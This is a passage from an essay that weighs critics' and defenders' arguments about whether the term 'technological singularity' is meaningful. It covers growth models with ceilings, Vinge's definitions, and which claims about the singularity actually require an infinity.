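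Tyler also says that people who describe the singularity as a point we can't see past are describing an event horizon, and he doubts that any such point exists. Some things are unpredictable after a few seconds and others are predictable for billions of years, so there is no single date at which prediction fails. He later added in *Against The Singularity* that forecasts are improving as people collect more data and build bigger computers, so the limit of what we can foresee keeps moving further away.

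Tyler is right that the limit on how far ahead we can forecast isn't fixed, but it could also move closer. If technology began to change ten times as fast, a forecast that used to hold for ten years might hold for only one.

His other main objection is that when a model breaks down, the fault is in the model and is not an event in the world. He goes too far in saying that modern theories uniting relativity and quantum physics have no singularities, because physicists have no confirmed theory of that kind. But his general point is sound, and two other critics support it with better examples.

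The first is the physicist Richard Jones, in *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical* (Soft Machines). Sam Edwards, who founded Jones's field, treated long-chain molecules as threads that wiggle at every scale. His equations produced infinities, but they worked very well for anything larger than an atom. Edwards didn't worry about the infinities, because he knew that real molecules are made of atoms and can't wiggle below the scale of an atom.

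Hut (2017), an astrophysicist, thinks futurists have misunderstood how physicists use the word "singularity". In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, he gives the example of an early model of the atom, in which electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the Sun. A quick calculation showed that in far less than a second they would lose energy and crash into the nucleus, where the force on them would be infinite. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, not that atoms were singularities, and eventually replaced the model with quantum theory.

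Jones also doubts that a single number can measure technological progress. He adds that the industrial revolution raised the growth rate only once, and that the rate then settled at a new level. He concludes that "singularity" is a metaphor that owes a lot to religion, and that metaphors may be "best left to creative writers".

In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten says he knows of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity. He adds that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially.

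Neither claim is quite right. Solomonoff had published a theoretical basis in 1985, although its assumptions may be wrong. In the comments on Felten's article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that population growth had risen from about 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, but thought the useful question was whether they could still reach 10% or 100% a year, which most people would count as a singularity.

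These objections form a trilemma. If "singularity" is literal, it refers to an artefact of the mathematics that will probably never occur in nature. If it is a metaphor for very rapid progress, the evidence doesn't support it, because the same data also fit an S-shaped curve that levels off. If it is neither literal nor a metaphor, the term is meaningless.

The trilemma is strongest against people who switch between meanings, using an infinite curve to make the prediction exciting and a metaphor to defend it. But its second part assumes that rapid progress would have to continue indefinitely. An S-shaped curve can level off after three doublings or after ninety, so knowing that growth will stop doesn't help much in predicting how far it will go. The third part doesn't apply to the two-part definition, which doesn't involve infinity but is still meaningful, because we can check whether machines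 design and build their successors without people.

### The case for keeping it

Defenders of the word also accept that a singularity marks the point where a model fails, and they think this makes the word useful. Sandberg points out that Newton's theory of gravity contains singularities too, because the force between two point masses becomes infinite as the distance between them falls to zero. Real planets would collide first, but the theory is still excellent for planets that are far apart. Sandberg would likewise judge a growth model by how well it fits past growth.

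In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette compared the change of regime they expected to a phase transition, such as the freezing of water. They also compared it to the breaking of materials, which is perhaps more helpful. Engineers sometimes forecast a landslide by measuring a slope's speed and calculating when it would become infinite. The speed never becomes infinite, but the slope often collapses around that time.

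A growth model with a ceiling shows why this can work. The power law with *p* = 2, starting at *A* = 1 with *k* = 0.5 a year, becomes infinite at year 2. Multiplying the growth rate by 1 − *A*/*K*, where *K* is the ceiling, hardly changes anything at first, but growth stops as *A* approaches *K*.

| Ceiling (*K*) | Halfway to the ceiling | 99% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 days after year 2 | 14 months after year 2 |
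| 1,000 | 3.6 days after year 2 | 7.7 days after year 2 |
| 1 million | 12 minutes after year 2 | 18 minutes after year 2 |

The singularity at year 2 is a good guide to when capability will get halfway to the ceiling, even though nothing becomes infinite. But it doesn't indicate how high the ceiling is. Two societies could calculate the same singularity date, yet one's machines could become ten times as capable and the other's a million times.

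The date is also useful only if nothing else limits growth first. World population growth, for example, peaked almost 60 years before the doomsday date. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) concludes that a coming slowdown is very hard to infer from this kind of data, and that the date of the singularity is practically unrelated to what eventually limits growth.

Even if the regime does change, the singularity doesn't show what the new regime will be. Sandberg describes a model by Rein Taagepera in which population, technology and natural resources affect one another. Growth is hyperbolic at first. If resources run out, population levels off and probably declines. If population becomes large while resources last, growth becomes doubly exponential.

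In another model that Sandberg reviews, larger cities produce more per person, so they grow faster and faster until they run short of resources. A major innovation can prevent collapse and start a new period of growth, but each period is shorter than the last. Innovations would eventually have to come infinitely often, so they only delay the singularity.

Kendiukhov argues for the strict definition partly because an equation with an infinity can describe a limited period accurately, as the doomsday equation did for population. Kendiukhov also argues that some kinds of extreme acceleration can't be modelled without a singularity. This is true of hyperbolic growth, but doubly exponential growth is also extreme and never becomes infinite. The strict definition's best advantage is that it is more precise than the alternatives, though this only matters to people comparing equations.

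Vinge used "singularity" in a looser sense, and two of his definitions don't mention anything infinite. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In a later interview in Marshall's *time will tell*, Vinge gave the short definition "the rise of superhuman intelligence via technology".

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) argues that the word comes from black holes, not mathematics. This fits Vinge, who compared the singularity to a black hole in 1983. It is less convincing for von Neumann, whose phrase Ulam reported about ten years before the term "black hole" became popular.

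Vinge's meaning doesn't require anything to become infinite, but "singularity" is still a strange word for it. He told Orban that people could no more understand what comes after the singularity than a goldfish could understand their interview. He then admitted that this might not matter if people became more intelligent along the way. If so, whether a point is a singularity would depend on how intelligent the observer is.

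### What is left without the infinity?

Most claims about the singularity don't depend on anything becoming infinite.

| Claim | Does it need an infinity? |
|---|---|
| Machines will design and build better machines without people | No |
| Generations will arrive faster and faster for a while | No |
| Machines will become far more intelligent than people | No |
| Progress will become too fast for laws and institutions | No; a tenfold speed-up might be enough |
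| Familiar ways of predicting the economy will fail | No; a large enough change of any kind could do this |
| Nobody will be able to foresee anything afterwards | No, and an infinity wouldn't prove it |
| Capability will pass every finite level by a certain date | Yes |
| We can calculate when growth must change from the date of the infinity | Yes, and the equation must hold almost until then |

Only the last two claims depend on the mathematical sense of "singularity". The first of these is almost certainly false for any measure of physical computing power. The other could be true, but the population forecast shows how wrong such a claim can be.

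The word also misleads people. Some think exponential growth leads to an infinity. Others, as Sandberg complains, notice that an infinity is impossible and dismiss the whole subject.

Tyler prefers Good's term, "intelligence explosion", and it is a better name for runaway design. An explosion can grow exponentially, become enormous and then run out of fuel, so the name doesn't suggest anything infinite. But it leaves out production, the second half of the definition.
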